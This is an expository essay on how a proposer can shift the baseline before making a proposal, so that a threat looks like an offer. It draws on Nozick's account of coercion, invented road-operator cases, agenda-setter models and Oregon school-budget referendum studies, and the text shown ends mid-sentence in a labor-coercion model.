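# Baseline manipulation: judging offers made by an agent that has already set the options

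## Threats, offers and the baseline that separates them

A threat is a proposal to leave someone worse off than some baseline unless she does what the proposer wants. An offer is a proposal that would leave her no worse off than the baseline even if she refused. The baseline is the situation to which one compares the proposal. People have taken it to be her life as it was, as it would normally have continued, or as it ought to have gone. Moral philosophers and lawyers care about the difference between threats and offers because consent under a serious threat often does not bind, while consent to an offer, even a poor one, usually does.

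Someone with enough control over another person's circumstances can exploit this comparison through baseline manipulation, which means changing the baseline, the situation with which others will compare a proposal, before making the proposal. He can take a thing away, wait, and sell it back, and the recipient may be glad of every proposal he makes along the way. Understanding why this is a problem requires some familiarity with the standard account of threats and offers, most of which comes from "Coercion", a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick.

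According to the history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, nearly all earlier writers, from Aquinas through Hobbes, Locke and Kant to the legal theorists of the twentieth century, took coercion to mean violence, punishment and the threat of these, chiefly by the state. Nozick set direct force aside and studied only proposals, where the victim still makes a choice. Kiener, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, such as pushing someone to the floor or locking her up, from volitional coercion, as when a robber says "your money or your life" and the victim has to hand the money over herself.

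### The same sentence from a robber and a salesman

A conditional proposal has a proposer and a recipient, who must accept or refuse it (P and Q in most of the literature). The proposer declares that he will bring about some consequence if and only if the recipient does a certain thing. A robber tells a passer-by that he will hurt her if she keeps her valuables and leave her alone if she hands them over. A travel salesman tells a customer that he will give her a holiday if she pays and no holiday if she does not. Both proposals have the same grammatical form. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pharmaceutical company could propose "your money or your life" as truthfully as a robber could, and it might be offering the drug that saves the patient.

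So the difference between a threat and an offer must lie outside the wording. The usual method is to split the proposal into its two branches, take the one in which the proposer does what the recipient likes less, and compare it with the baseline. For the passer-by, that is the branch in which the robber hurts her. People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so this branch leaves her worse off than the baseline, and the robber is making a threat. For the customer, it is the branch in which she gets no holiday. People don't normally get free holidays, so this branch leaves her at the baseline, and the salesman is making an offer.

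"Likes less" refers to how the recipient ranks the things the proposer would do, leaving aside what she would give up by complying. Otherwise every bad bargain would be a threat. A customer who is quoted an absurd price for the holiday would be worse off if she paid it, but the quote isn't a threat, because she can decline and lose nothing.

Some proposals, which philosophers call throffers, combine a threat with an offer. "Sign, and I will pay you double; refuse, and I will smash your windows" would leave the recipient above the baseline if she complied and below it if she refused. In 1975, Hillel Steiner defined threats, offers and throffers by ranking how desirable three outcomes are to the recipient: complying with the proposal (*a*), refusing it (*b*), and the course of events without any proposal (*n*).

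- Offer: *a* > *b* = *n*
- Threat: *n* > *a* > *b*
- Throffer: *a* > *n* > *b*

Stevens (1988) objects in *Coercive Offers* that a proposal may be an offer even though the recipient would do better to refuse it (*b* > *a*), as with the overpriced holiday. The branch method handles this case. It also classes throffers as threats, because their refusal branch falls below the baseline. That seems the right result for anyone judging the proposal, since the double pay does nothing for a recipient who wants to refuse and keep her windows intact. Steiner has already chosen a baseline by defining *n* as what would have happened without the proposal, which is only one of the candidates.

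### When a threat coerces

Making a threat is not yet coercing anyone. Nozick started from a list of conditions that he took from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and he repaired it with counterexamples, which the course handout *Coercion* (2026) goes through one at a time. On the finished list, the proposer coerces the recipient into not doing something when:

- he threatens to bring about some consequence if she does it, or to have someone else bring it about, and he knows that he is threatening her;
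- the consequence makes doing it substantially less attractive to her;
- part of his reason for attaching the consequence is that it worsens this alternative for her;
- she does not do it;
- part of her reason for holding back is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely;
- she knows that he has threatened her;
- she would end up worse off if she did it and the consequence followed.

Several of these conditions are there to exclude particular cases. Suppose a gunman shouts "one more step, and you are dead", and his hearer stops because she thinks he is warning her about a loose rock overhead. He has not coerced her, because she did not know he was threatening her. Nor is a hearer coerced if she understands the threat but gives way only because she would hate to upset him, and not because of the penalty. A man who says he will switch off his hearing aid if his companion utters another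 word has not coerced her into silence either, since she would lose only her listener by going on.

Nozick's condition about the proposer's reason requires that he attached the penalty at least partly to make refusal worse. He need not want the other person to comply. Suppose a robber hopes his victim will refuse to pay, because he has bet a friend that she will. He fully intends to kill her if she refuses. If she pays, he has still coerced her. The shorter list of six conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which simplifies Nozick's original, does include the condition that the proposer aims to stop the other person from acting.

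The same condition separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that he will close the plant if the workers vote for a union. If he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing in order to sway the vote, he is threatening them. If he would close anyway and announces it only to inform them, he is warning them. The *Coercion* handout marks a third case as disputed, in which the employer would close anyway but announces it in order to sway the vote. This employer has the threatener's motive for speaking, but he is not closing the plant to influence the workers.

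Nozick also holds that coercion has to succeed. If the recipient defies the threat and takes the consequences, someone has threatened her but not coerced her. Most philosophers agree, though Grant Lamond and some others count the attempt itself as coercion. They regard coercion as a technique, and think that whether someone used it should not depend on how the victim responds. This disagreement matters less to someone who has to judge a proposal before the recipient answers, or to write a rule about proposals. That person needs to know whether the proposal is a threat, which requires a baseline.

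### What would happen and what ought to happen

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Each of those adjectives has two senses. For example, a teacher can expect her pupils to cheat, which is a prediction, or expect them to be honest, which may be a demand. The *predictive* baseline, which Kiener calls statistical, is what would normally happen to the recipient. The *moralized* baseline is what would happen to her if the proposer treated her as he ought to. Usually it makes no difference which baseline one uses. For example, people do not normally shoot passers-by for keeping their purses, and they ought not to.

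In Nozick's best-known example, the predictive and moralized baselines lead to different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says that he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs a certain task. If the slave refuses, he will be beaten as on any other morning, so on the predictive baseline he is no worse off and the owner is making an offer. On the moralized baseline the slave would not be beaten, or even enslaved, so refusing leaves him worse off and the owner is making a threat. Hardly anyone who hears the story thinks that the owner is only making an offer.

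The case of the addict is meant to show that the moralized baseline is not always the right one. In Nozick's version, a supplier who usually sells an addict his dose for $20 tells him one day that he must beat someone up instead of paying. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman 1981) retells the case with a disagreeable task on top of the $20. If the addict refuses, he gets no dose. That is worse than what normally happens, so on the normal baseline the supplier is threatening him. It is no worse than what ought to happen, assuming the supplier ought not to sell the drug at all, so on the moralized baseline there is no threat. Nozick thinks the supplier is making both a threat (to withhold the usual sale) and an offer (drugs for beating someone up). If a stranger proposed the same exchange, Nozick would call it only an offer, because nobody expects drugs from a stranger.

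| Proposer | If the recipient refuses | On the predictive baseline | On the moralized baseline | Baseline the recipient prefers | Nozick's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | harm | threat (normally no harm) | threat (ought to be no harm) | the two agree | threat |
| Travel salesman | no holiday | offer (normally no free holiday) | offer (he owes her none) | the two agree | offer |
| Slave owner | a beating | offer (normally a beating) | threat (ought to be no beating) | moralized | threat |
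| Drug supplier | no dose | threat (normally a dose for $20) | offer (ought to be no dose) | predictive | threat |

### Letting the recipient's preference decide

The last two columns show Nozick's rule for cases where the baselines diverge, which is to use the one the recipient prefers. The slave prefers what morality requires to what usually happens, while the addict prefers his usual dose. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient below the baseline she prefers.

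To explain why her preference should have this power, Zimmerman asks in what sense a robber's victim is unfree. Once the gun is out, she does exactly what she most wants to do, since she would rather lose her money than her life. His answer is that she wanted not to face the choice at all, and the robber frustrated that wish. On this view, a proposal is a threat when the recipient strongly prefers not to move from the situation before the proposal into the situation it creates. The recipient's wishes can then also settle which earlier situation is the relevant one.

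Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter less when the baselines agree than when they diverge, and he would let them set the baseline in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the problem is that people can want almost anything. A worker who shirks would prefer to keep his wages, and a customer who has not paid her bill would prefer free electricity. If those preferences set the baseline, dismissal and disconnection count as coercive threats. Nozick's rule avoids this problem because the recipient chooses between only two courses of events, and her wishes determine neither of them.

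A more serious worry is that the predictive baseline follows local habits, good or bad. In Nozick's example, a rescuer names a price for saving a drowning man. He is threatening to withhold something normal if people there routinely save the drowning, but making an offer if they routinely let strangers drown. The moralized baseline makes the second case a threat too, as long as one accepts a duty to rescue. It does not help with ordinary trade, such as when a shop that has sold bread at one price for a year raises it sharply. The *Coercion* handout treats this as perhaps a bad or unfair offer but surely not a threat, and suggests that the addict's supplier could equally well say that the terms of his offer have changed.

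Zimmerman, following Harry Frankfurt, also discusses the price rise, and he considers whether the customer can get a better price from another seller. If she can, the proposal is merely unattractive, whatever this seller used to charge. The addict presumably has no other supplier, and that may be a bigger reason his case looks like a threat than the supplier's past prices.

Zimmerman also objects to using two baselines at all, because one then needs two explanations of why coercion is wrong. The slave case is easy to explain, because the owner is proposing a beating that he has no right to give. The supplier owes the addict nothing, so anything wrong with his proposal needs a different explanation. It seems fair to criticize the rule as untidy for this reason, but it is less clear that the objection counts against the rule's verdicts.

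### Exploitation and coercive offers

People who call a proposal unfair are often objecting to exploitation rather than to a threat. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, whether or not one caused it, and it tends to show in how the gains are divided. For example, an employer with the only jobs in the district can pay workers a small fraction of what their work is worth to him. His proposal is still an offer relative to their situation without the job, because accepting it leaves them better off.

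Calling a proposal a *coercive offer* is a stronger accusation. The phrase means a proposal that improves on the recipient's present situation but, according to those who use the phrase, still coerces her. In Joel Feinberg's example, a rich man offers to pay for the treatment that would save a poor woman's child if she has sex with him. He did not cause the illness or the poverty, but Feinberg thinks he coerces her because she has no acceptable way to refuse. Zimmerman also requires that the proposer be actively keeping the recipient from something better. If the proposer merely finds her in difficulty, Zimmerman would call it exploitation.

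Joan McGregor judges coercion by bargaining power rather than by comparison with a baseline. On her account, the stronger party coerces the weaker if the weaker depends on the stronger, and the stronger has influence over whether some serious evil befalls the weaker and takes advantage of that influence. It doesn't matter how the imbalance arose. The district's only employer might then be coercing his workers as well as exploiting them, at least if they would lose their health or their lives by refusing.

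### What hangs on the label

An offer adds an option to those the recipient already had, while a threat removes the option of refusing and staying as she was. This is the main reason theorists associate threats with a loss of freedom, although coercion and unfreedom do not always occur together. A successful bluffer coerces his victim even though she could in fact have refused without harm. On Nozick's view, a man who does not know that he would be caught and punished for robbing a bank is unfree to rob it, although nobody has coerced him.

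Blame and consent depend more directly on whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Someone who damages a stranger's car because a man has threatened to cut off her arm is hardly to blame, but someone who does it for a fee is. If someone agrees to a contract, to sex or to a medical procedure because of a threat, the agreement may be void. Wanting a more generous offer does not normally void an agreement.

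The threat must also be bad enough. Zimmerman states this as an inequality:

*u*(complying and escaping the penalty) − *u*(refusing and suffering it) ≥ a threshold,

where *u* is the value of the outcome to the recipient. "Your money or your life" clears any threshold. "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together" clears none, because she would sooner have tied shoelaces than lose the money. Zimmerman admits to having no clear view about a man who demands $199 on pain of throwing ink over a $200 blazer, and he doubts that more precision is available. Alan Wertheimer, who judges threats by what the recipient has a right to, likewise adds that she must have no reasonable choice except to give in.

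How bad a threat must be to count as coercive seems to depend on the purpose of the judgment. Kiener imagines a threat to break someone's window. The threat may be enough to wrong her, but it would not excuse her for killing a third person, and it might not cancel her consent to a contract, since she could let the window be broken and claim damages. Kimberly Ferzan takes this to show that one set of conditions applies more or less strictly in different settings, while Mitchell Berman thinks the conditions themselves differ. On either view, someone who writes a rule against coercive proposals has to decide whether a breach should void the agreement, excuse the recipient, or condemn the proposer.

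### When the proposer sets the baseline

The accounts above assume that the baseline is already set before the proposer acts. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, describes most work since Nozick as focused on the person under threat, whose prior situation serves as the baseline. A proposer who acts early enough can influence that situation before making the proposal.

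Suppose that a slave owner who has never beaten anyone begins daily beatings this month because he plans to sell relief from them next month. By then beatings are the normal course of events, so his proposal is an offer on the predictive baseline. The moralized baseline, in which the slave is not beaten, is unchanged. Because the slave prefers that baseline, Nozick's rule still classifies the proposal as a threat, despite the month of beatings.

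The drug supplier does better by stopping sales for some weeks before telling the addict that he can have a dose if he beats someone up. By then the predictive baseline has dropped to no dose, which was the moralized baseline all along. Because the two baselines now agree, the addict's preference between them no longer matters. The same demand would have been a threat on the day the supplier stopped selling, but after the wait it is an offer. Under Nozick's rule, therefore, a proposer cannot lower the baseline below what he owes the recipient, but he can withdraw something she merely relied on and later offer it back on new terms.

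It is unclear how long the proposer must wait before the new baseline counts as normal, because the idea of a normal course of events doesn't fix how far back to look. We also can't forbid every withdrawal, because suppliers retire, prices go up and people tire of doing favours, mostly without meaning to manipulate anyone. An observer who arrives late may see the same proposal and the same grateful recipient whether the withdrawal was innocent or calculated. This leaves the question of whether to call a proposal a threat or an offer when the proposer has chosen the baseline himself.

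## Record the whole sequence of moves, not only the last proposal

Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, starts from the power to withhold benefits. Officials have wide discretion over public housing, ration books, academic grants and parole, and a rich employer can cut off a poor man's work. In one extreme case, which Zimmerman retells, a dictator wants his subjects to perform a series of disagreeable tasks. He takes away all their civil rights and liberties to gain leverage, then gradually returns them as privileges that depend on the tasks. His subjects have reason to welcome each proposal as long as the task is less unpleasant than going without the liberty.

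Each proposal is an offer when compared with the subjects' situation that morning. If a man refuses to dig a ditch in exchange for the right to travel, he still lacks that right, as he did the day before. By the end, though, the subjects have worked for liberties they used to have for nothing. Lyons and Zimmerman agree that the dictator's offers are coercive. Lyons explains this by what the dictator ought to have done, and Zimmerman by the fact that the dictator himself removed his subjects from the situation they preferred. Both explanations depend on what happened before the first offer. Zimmerman calls it "all-important how Q came to be in such a vulnerable position", where Q is the recipient.

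The dictator is an easy case because he took the liberties away himself, had no right to do so, and did it to get the tasks done. To find out which of these facts matter, we need cases where only some of them are true.

### Five cases about a road

A road operator and a resident deal with each other over how she gets to work and to market. Her welfare starts at 100 units a month. All the figures are monthly, so if she agrees to a task, she performs it every month. The numbers are invented, and her gains and losses are assumed to add together.

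In the *blocked-access case*, the resident reaches the main road by an old public track, which she has a right to use and which does not depend on the operator. The track is worth 40 of her 100 units. The operator puts a barrier across it, leaving her with 60. He then offers to restore half the access, worth 20, if she performs a task requiring time and effort worth 15 to her. If she refuses, she stays at 60, and if she accepts, she has 60 + 20 − 15 = 65. After she accepts, he offers the other half on the same terms, so she has 65 if she refuses and 70 if she accepts. Each offer gains her 5, but the whole sequence leaves her 30 worse off, because she has done two tasks to regain access she already had. The operator loses 5 by blocking the track, and each task is worth 18 to him.

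The *ended-favour case* has the same numbers, but the 40 comes from a link road that the operator built across his own land. He let her use it for free, though he never owed her access. He closes it, again at a cost of 5, and sells the access back to her in two halves.

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's essay put a similar contrast to him. In one case, a man steals a car that its owner needs to earn a living, then offers to return it if the owner does a moderately disagreeable task. In the other, the person who needs the car had stolen it from the man years earlier, and the man takes it back and makes the same offer. The person who needs the car loses the same thing in both cases, and only the ownership differs. Zimmerman considers the first offer plainly coercive but is not sure about the second.

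In the *neglect case*, the operator lets the track decay until the resident has lost the 40. He did not cause the decay, but he could have stopped it. Once she is down to 60, he makes the same two offers, each to repair half the track in return for a task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* includes a starker version of the problem. Throwing someone overboard violates her rights, but it is less clear that refusing her an easy rescue does. If it doesn't, a passer-by who demands an exorbitant price to rescue a drowning woman is not threatening her.

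In the *dependence case*, the operator starts a free shuttle, which raises the resident's welfare by 40, to 140. The shuttle does everything her own transport arrangements did, so she drops them. They had been worth 20 to her, but losing them doesn't lower her welfare while the shuttle runs. The operator then tells her that she can keep using the shuttle only if she performs tasks that lower her welfare by 30. If she accepts, she has 140 − 30 = 110. If she refuses, she loses the 40 he had added and no longer has her old arrangements, which leaves her with 140 − 40 − 20 = 80.

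Lyons gives another case of this kind, which Zimmerman also cites. A donor who has supported a college for years threatens to stop unless it admits more women. He never owed the college the money, and his demand may even be just, yet both philosophers think he is making a coercive threat.

Finally, in the *cost-saving case*, the operator closes a road he owns, which saves him 10 whether or not the resident later accepts an offer from him. The closure takes her from 100 to 60, and he makes her the same two offers as in the blocked-access case.

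### Judging each proposal by the situation just before it

The simplest baseline is the recipient's situation just before the proposal. Stevens defines the "preproposal situation" this way in *Coercive Offers*. This baseline is attractive because a judge needs only the facts at the time of the proposal, without a theory of rights or any earlier history. The table applies it to the five cases.

| Case | Just before the first proposal | Refuse / accept | Just before the second proposal | Refuse / accept | Label |
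|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | 60 | 60 / 65 | 65 | 65 / 70 | two offers |
| Ended favour | 60 | 60 / 65 | 65 | 65 / 70 | two offers |
| Neglect | 60 | 60 / 65 | 65 | 65 / 70 | two offers |
| Dependence | 140 | 80 / 110 | no second proposal | – | threat |
| Cost-saving | 60 | 60 / 65 | 65 | 65 / 70 | two offers |

This baseline flags only dependence, even though that is the only case in which the resident can end up with more than the 100 she started with. It misses the other four, in which she ends up with 70 if she accepts everything and 60 if she accepts nothing.

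A good test may not need to flag all five, because many people would see nothing wrong with closing a road to save money and later offering to reopen it for a price. But hardly anyone would judge that operator the same way as the one who barricades a public track, and this baseline gives no reason to treat them differently.

Even the verdict on dependence holds only because the operator announces the withdrawal and the condition together, while the resident still has 140. If he had stopped the shuttle a month before naming his terms, as the drug supplier could, she would have had 80 just before the proposal. Refusing would leave her at 80 and accepting would bring her to 110, so the same terms would count as a generous offer. In all five cases, an operator who waited a little before naming his terms could make them count as an offer under this baseline.

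The reverse is true of blocked access. Suppose the operator had gone to the resident while she still had 100 and told her to perform both tasks or lose the track. If she refused, she would have 60. If she complied, she would keep her access but lose 30 through the work, leaving her with 70. Most people would call this a threat. Yet she ends up with the same 60 or 70 in the blocked-access case if she refuses both offers or accepts both. The only difference is that the operator puts up the barrier before asking.

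Stevens makes the same change of order with two highwaymen. The first points a gun at a traveller and demands her money or her life. The second points a gun at a traveller and tells her he is going to kill her. Later, with the gun still at her head, he demands her money or her life. By then she expects to die whatever she does, so she welcomes his proposal as a way out. Stevens accepts that the second highwayman is making an offer, but thinks it would be absurd for him to plead this in his defence. He concludes that offers can be coercive just as threats can.

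If we accept that conclusion, we keep the baseline but give up the idea that only threats coerce. The judge then has to find out which offers are coercive, and in the highwayman's case she has to go back to his first announcement to do so.

The usual focus on proposals leaves out such first moves. When the highwayman announces the killing, he demands nothing, so he is making what the *Notes to Coercion* call an unconditional threat. Philosophers who write about coercion usually reserve the word "threat" for statements meant to influence what the hearer does, and the operator's barrier is not a statement.

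According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute over whether offers can coerce may be largely verbal. If someone has kept the recipient from reaching a better bargaining position, the coercion seems to lie in that earlier act, and his later proposal can still be called an offer. This seems a sensible way to divide the question. It would let a judge condemn the earlier act without relabeling the offers, and it also requires the judge to examine that act.

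### Ways to move a baseline

The most direct way is *worsening*, in which the proposer takes away or damages something the recipient has. The operator does this in the blocked-access and ended-favour cases. The cost-saving closure has the same effect on the recipient, though the operator gains from it even if no deal follows. The proposer can also act long before the harm appears. In one of Zimmerman's examples, a man knows that someone who cannot swim is going boating, and removes the lifejacket from the boat. When the boat capsizes, he offers a rescue that would be easy for him in return for the boater's life savings. Zimmerman thinks this offer ought to count as coercive, although the man did not push anyone into the water. The second highwayman case shows that a proposer may not have to change anything physically if the recipient believes his announcement.

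*Making bad treatment regular* takes longer. The slave owner's daily beatings made beatings the normal course of events. Zimmerman takes a quieter example from Lyons. A man has owed money for so long that his creditor has almost given up on getting it back. The creditor makes one last plea, and the debtor agrees to pay if the creditor first does an unpleasant job for him. Payment on any terms looks like an improvement because nobody expects the debtor to pay anymore, even though he did no new harm just before the proposal. The operator could do the same by leaving his barrier up for ten years, until new neighbours think of the track as closed.

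A proposer can also *close exits*, removing the recipient's alternatives while leaving her possessions alone. In the encyclopedia's example, an employer on an island offers a destitute person a job at very low pay while preventing anyone from building a boat. In Zimmerman's example, a man quietly buys up the market in penicillin and then offers some to an infected patient at an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the man coerces the patient, but he would call the same price exploitation if an accident had destroyed all the penicillin except the man's.

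On Stevens's criteria, a drug supplier who demands that an addict assault someone in return for the drug is making an offer if the addict can easily buy it elsewhere, and a throffer if he can't. Stevens is uneasy about this result because it would also make every price rise by a monopolist a throffer. Still, it gives the judge a reason to ask whether there used to be another seller and what happened to that seller.

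In *creating reliance*, the recipient removes her own alternatives. The resident gave up her own transport because the shuttle was better, which was a reasonable decision at the time. If she had kept it, refusing would have left her at 100 rather than 80. This can happen without anyone deceiving her, and the operator may have started the shuttle with no plan to charge for it.

Lyons describes a version in which a man gets someone to need a thing he has, then proposes nothing and waits until she begs for it on any terms. Lyons calls this "hyper-coercive". His formula for coercion requires the coercer to propose the exchange, so it leaves this case out, as he notes in a footnote. A rule that covers only the person who speaks first would leave it out too.

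The last way is *rewriting entitlements*, which changes what the recipient has a right to. The dictator does this when he turns liberties into privileges. The encyclopedia quotes a real example from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1848 that the law made everything a wife acquired her husband's property and compelled her to live with him. Mill thought this gave some ground for regarding everything she did as done under coercion. Under such a law, a husband who hands his wife part of her earnings is giving her a gift, and he can attach conditions to it.

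The road operator could use the same method by persuading the council to sell him the public track before he blocks it. On paper, he would then be closing a track he owns. This method is a more serious problem than the others for anyone who hopes to use the recipient's rights as a fixed baseline, because it changes her legal rights too.

A proposer who would profit from a lower baseline can get one by waiting, if something is already decaying and he is the person who could repair it. Such neglect does not belong on this list because he makes no move. A judge who looks only for things he did will therefore miss it.

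### What the judge has to record

The judge therefore needs a history of the two parties' dealings as well as the last proposal. For the blocked-access case, with dates added, that history might look like this.

| Date | Event | Who brought it about | If she refuses | Her welfare afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | public track open | – | – | 100 |
| 1 March | barrier goes up | operator | he gives her no choice | 60 |
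| 1 April | half the access for a task; she accepts | operator proposes | 60 | 65 |
| 1 May | the other half for a task; she accepts | operator proposes | 65 | 70 |

The dates show the order of events, which is the only difference between this case and the plain threat to block the track. They also show how long the operator waited between the barrier and the first offer. Neither a short gap nor a long one settles whether he planned the sale, but the judge needs the dates to consider the question.

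Choosing where to begin the history is harder. In the dependence case, a history that starts with the resident at 100 shows a gain of 10 if she accepts the operator's terms. One that starts a month later, with the shuttle running, shows a loss of 30. A reasonable practice is to start before the first change that the proposer made, or could have prevented, to what he is selling or to her alternatives. For the shuttle, this means starting at 100 and recording the 140 as well. This prevents the proposer from setting the baseline by choosing when the history starts, though it still leaves open which of the two figures is the right one.

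The entry for who caused a change often needs more than a name. In the neglect case, the judge should write that the track decayed and that the operator could have stopped it, because "nobody" would be misleading and "the operator" would be false. She should also note who is keeping a bad situation in place, since that person may not have created it. Zimmerman holds that a slave owner who did not do the original enslaving still makes a coercive proposal if he prevents the slave from freeing himself.

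The recipient's *fallback* is what she actually gets if she turns the proposal down. It can differ from what the proposer announced, because he may be bluffing or may change his mind, and it can keep changing after the refusal. Suppose the resident turns down the April offer and the operator blocks her other road the following week. A judge who stopped recording on the day of the refusal would put the fallback at 60, which is too high. If this happened after several refusals, the resident might reasonably conclude that the later "offers" carried an unspoken threat.

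Who raised the matter first is also worth recording, given Lyons's beggar, and so is what the recipient knew. Lyons thinks an offer may wrong someone without coercing her if she wrongly believes that she is not entitled to easier terms and that the proposer would not ordinarily give them. A newcomer who never learned that the track was public might sincerely describe the operator as generous. Her gratitude is evidence of what she believed about the baseline, but the judge still has to find out who put up the barrier.

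The history should also include the operator's own costs and gains. The ended-favour and cost-saving cases can look the same to the resident, since in both she loses a road that belongs to him and then buys access back in two halves. But closing the road costs him 5 in the ended-favour case and saves him 10 in the cost-saving case.

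## How much a proposer gains by worsening the fallback

In the blocked-access case, the road operator spends 5 on a barrier and gets tasks worth 36 to him, a gain of 31. He could have hired the resident to do the same tasks, but she would have wanted at least 15 for each, so he would have gained at most 6. Outside this invented example, the size of the gain depends on how much more the recipient will concede as her fallback gets worse. Economists and political scientists have modelled this relationship, and Oregon's unusual system of school funding let them measure part of it.

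### A voter who can only say yes or no

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Romer and Rosenthal studied an official, called the agenda setter, who alone decides which budget goes to a public vote. If the voters reject his budget, spending goes to a fallback level. Romer and Rosenthal assume that he wants to spend as much as he can, perhaps because he is a school superintendent who sincerely believes in schools.

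Take a single voter who wants spending of 100 and dislikes deviations equally in both directions. If the fallback *r* is below 100, refusing leaves her 100 − *r* short of what she wants. She will put up with an equally large overspend to avoid that, so she accepts anything up to

100 + (100 − *r*) = 200 − *r*.

The setter can obtain 120 with a fallback of 80, 140 with a fallback of 60, and 200 with a fallback of 0. In each case she is no better off than if she had refused.

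Romer and Rosenthal prove a similar result for many voters. If one fallback is worse than another for everyone, the setter never gets a smaller budget under the worse one. Their example is a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to build a new one. The worse the old bridge, the larger the budget voters will approve for the new one, although a cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same size of new bridge whatever the old one's condition. A department that wanted a large budget would therefore have a reason to let the old bridge rust.

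In Romer and Rosenthal's original model, the setter cannot worsen the fallback, because the law fixes it, typically at zero or at last year's spending. They describe the setter as threatening the voters, but he did nothing to put them in a weak position, so this is closer to exploitation than to baseline manipulation. They add that an agency may well prefer a rule that sets its fallback low, so they warn that zero-base budgeting, which makes programmes justify their whole budget afresh, could strengthen the agencies that reformers wanted to restrain.

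### When the setter can choose the fallback

Suppose the setter can lower the fallback from 80 before the vote, and that lowering it by *d* costs him *d*²/80, in the same units as the spending he values.

| Fallback | Highest budget she accepts | Distance from the 100 she wants | Cost to the setter | Budget minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | 20 | 0 | 120 |
| 60 | 140 | 40 | 5 | 135 |
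| 40 | 160 | 60 | 20 | 140 |
| 20 | 180 | 80 | 45 | 135 |
| 0 | 200 | 100 | 80 | 120 |

Each step down brings him another 20 in spending, but the first step costs 5 and the last costs 35. He does best by stopping at 40, which gains him 20 after costs and leaves the voter 40 further from the budget she wants. If every unit cost the same, he would lower the fallback all the way to zero if a unit cost less than 1, and not lower it at all if a unit cost more.

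As in the blocked-access case, the recipient's whole loss comes from the earlier move, here the cut from 80 to 40.

### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school districts came close to the conditions of the original model. Each district could raise a certain amount of local tax without a vote, but needed a majority in a referendum to spend more. The state tied that amount to the district's spending in 1916 and let it grow by 6% a year, so a base of $10,000 in 1916 allowed about $250,000 in 1971. Many districts had a base of zero. As late as 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year, according to Education Week (1989), and in several instances schools had shut because voters refused.

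These fallbacks are useful for research because nobody running a school in 1971 could change what the district had spent in 1916. If setters were exploiting low fallbacks, districts that had them should have proposed larger budgets than otherwise similar districts.

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 districts in the 1971–72 school year. The local part of the fallback averaged $258 per student, with a standard deviation of $151, while first proposals averaged $957. They controlled for family income, the share of school costs that a household paid in tax, and the number of students per family. They also estimated that a fallback below about $211 per student would not keep schools open. Districts just below this threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 4% to 25%.

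This supports the idea that the setter gains from a prospect of closure, but it does not match the simple model, in which each dollar off the fallback adds a dollar to the budget. Above the threshold, districts with higher fallbacks proposed more, whereas the model predicts that they would propose less. On the published estimates, a district with a fallback of twice the threshold would have proposed about as much as one facing closure. Romer and Rosenthal had already concluded that the effect could go either way when turnout is uncertain. The researchers assumed a constant effect below the threshold, so they did not test whether a fallback of zero gave the setter more than one of $200.

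Voters judged the budget against the fallback they believed they faced. State aid averaged $229 per student and arrived whether or not the local budget passed, but people voted as if it did not exist. Counting the aid would have put nearly every district above the threshold. A superintendent could therefore benefit when voters believed the fallback was worse than it was, just as Stevens's second highwayman only needed his victim to believe his announcement. But the danger was real, since some districts did close their schools for several months after failed votes.

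Rejecting a budget rarely brought voters a much better proposal. The first budget failed in 42 of the 111 districts. Sixteen of these districts proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. All 111 districts had passed a budget by the fourth vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that more people who feared a closure may have voted in the later rounds, and that some opponents may have changed their minds as a closure came nearer.

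*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, a study of referendums held between 1981 and 1986, also found that large districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to obtain more spending than voters wanted. But in this study large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, whereas in the 1971–72 data the aid came on top of local taxes.

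A change in the fallback itself provides better evidence. In 1987 Oregon's voters approved a "safety net" that let a district keep the previous year's levy if its new one failed. That year, 19 districts fell back on it after failed votes in August and 18 more after votes on 15 September (The Christian Science Monitor, *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*, 1987). The fallback had often been zero or close to it, but from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter?* and found that the higher fallback sharply limited setters' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets.

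The result fits an odd implication of the 1978 model, that most voters may be better off if officials can spend some money without voter approval. In the example above, guaranteeing the setter 80 instead of nothing reduces the largest budget he can obtain from 200 to 120.

None of these officials had lowered the fallback themselves. The Oregon studies therefore help estimate how much a proposer gains from a low fallback, but not how often proposers create one.

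### An employer who pays to make refusal worse

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) lets the proposer choose how bad the fallback is. An employer meets a worker, offers her a contract and, at the same time, decides how much to spend on coercion. The paper uses the word "guns" for this coercion, which includes anything that makes it harder for her to walk away, such as armed guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favor the employer. In one extension of the model, employers choose their level of coercion before they meet any workers.

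If the worker refuses the proposer's offer, she receives *ū* − *g*, where *ū* is what she could get elsewhere and *g* is the harm he can do her as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work raises the probability *a* that the job succeeds. She has no wealth, so he cannot fine her, but he can pay her after a success and punish her after a failure.

Making refusal worse by one unit allows the employer to cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage with probability *a*, so the extra unit of coercion saves him *a* on average, and he keeps adding coercion until

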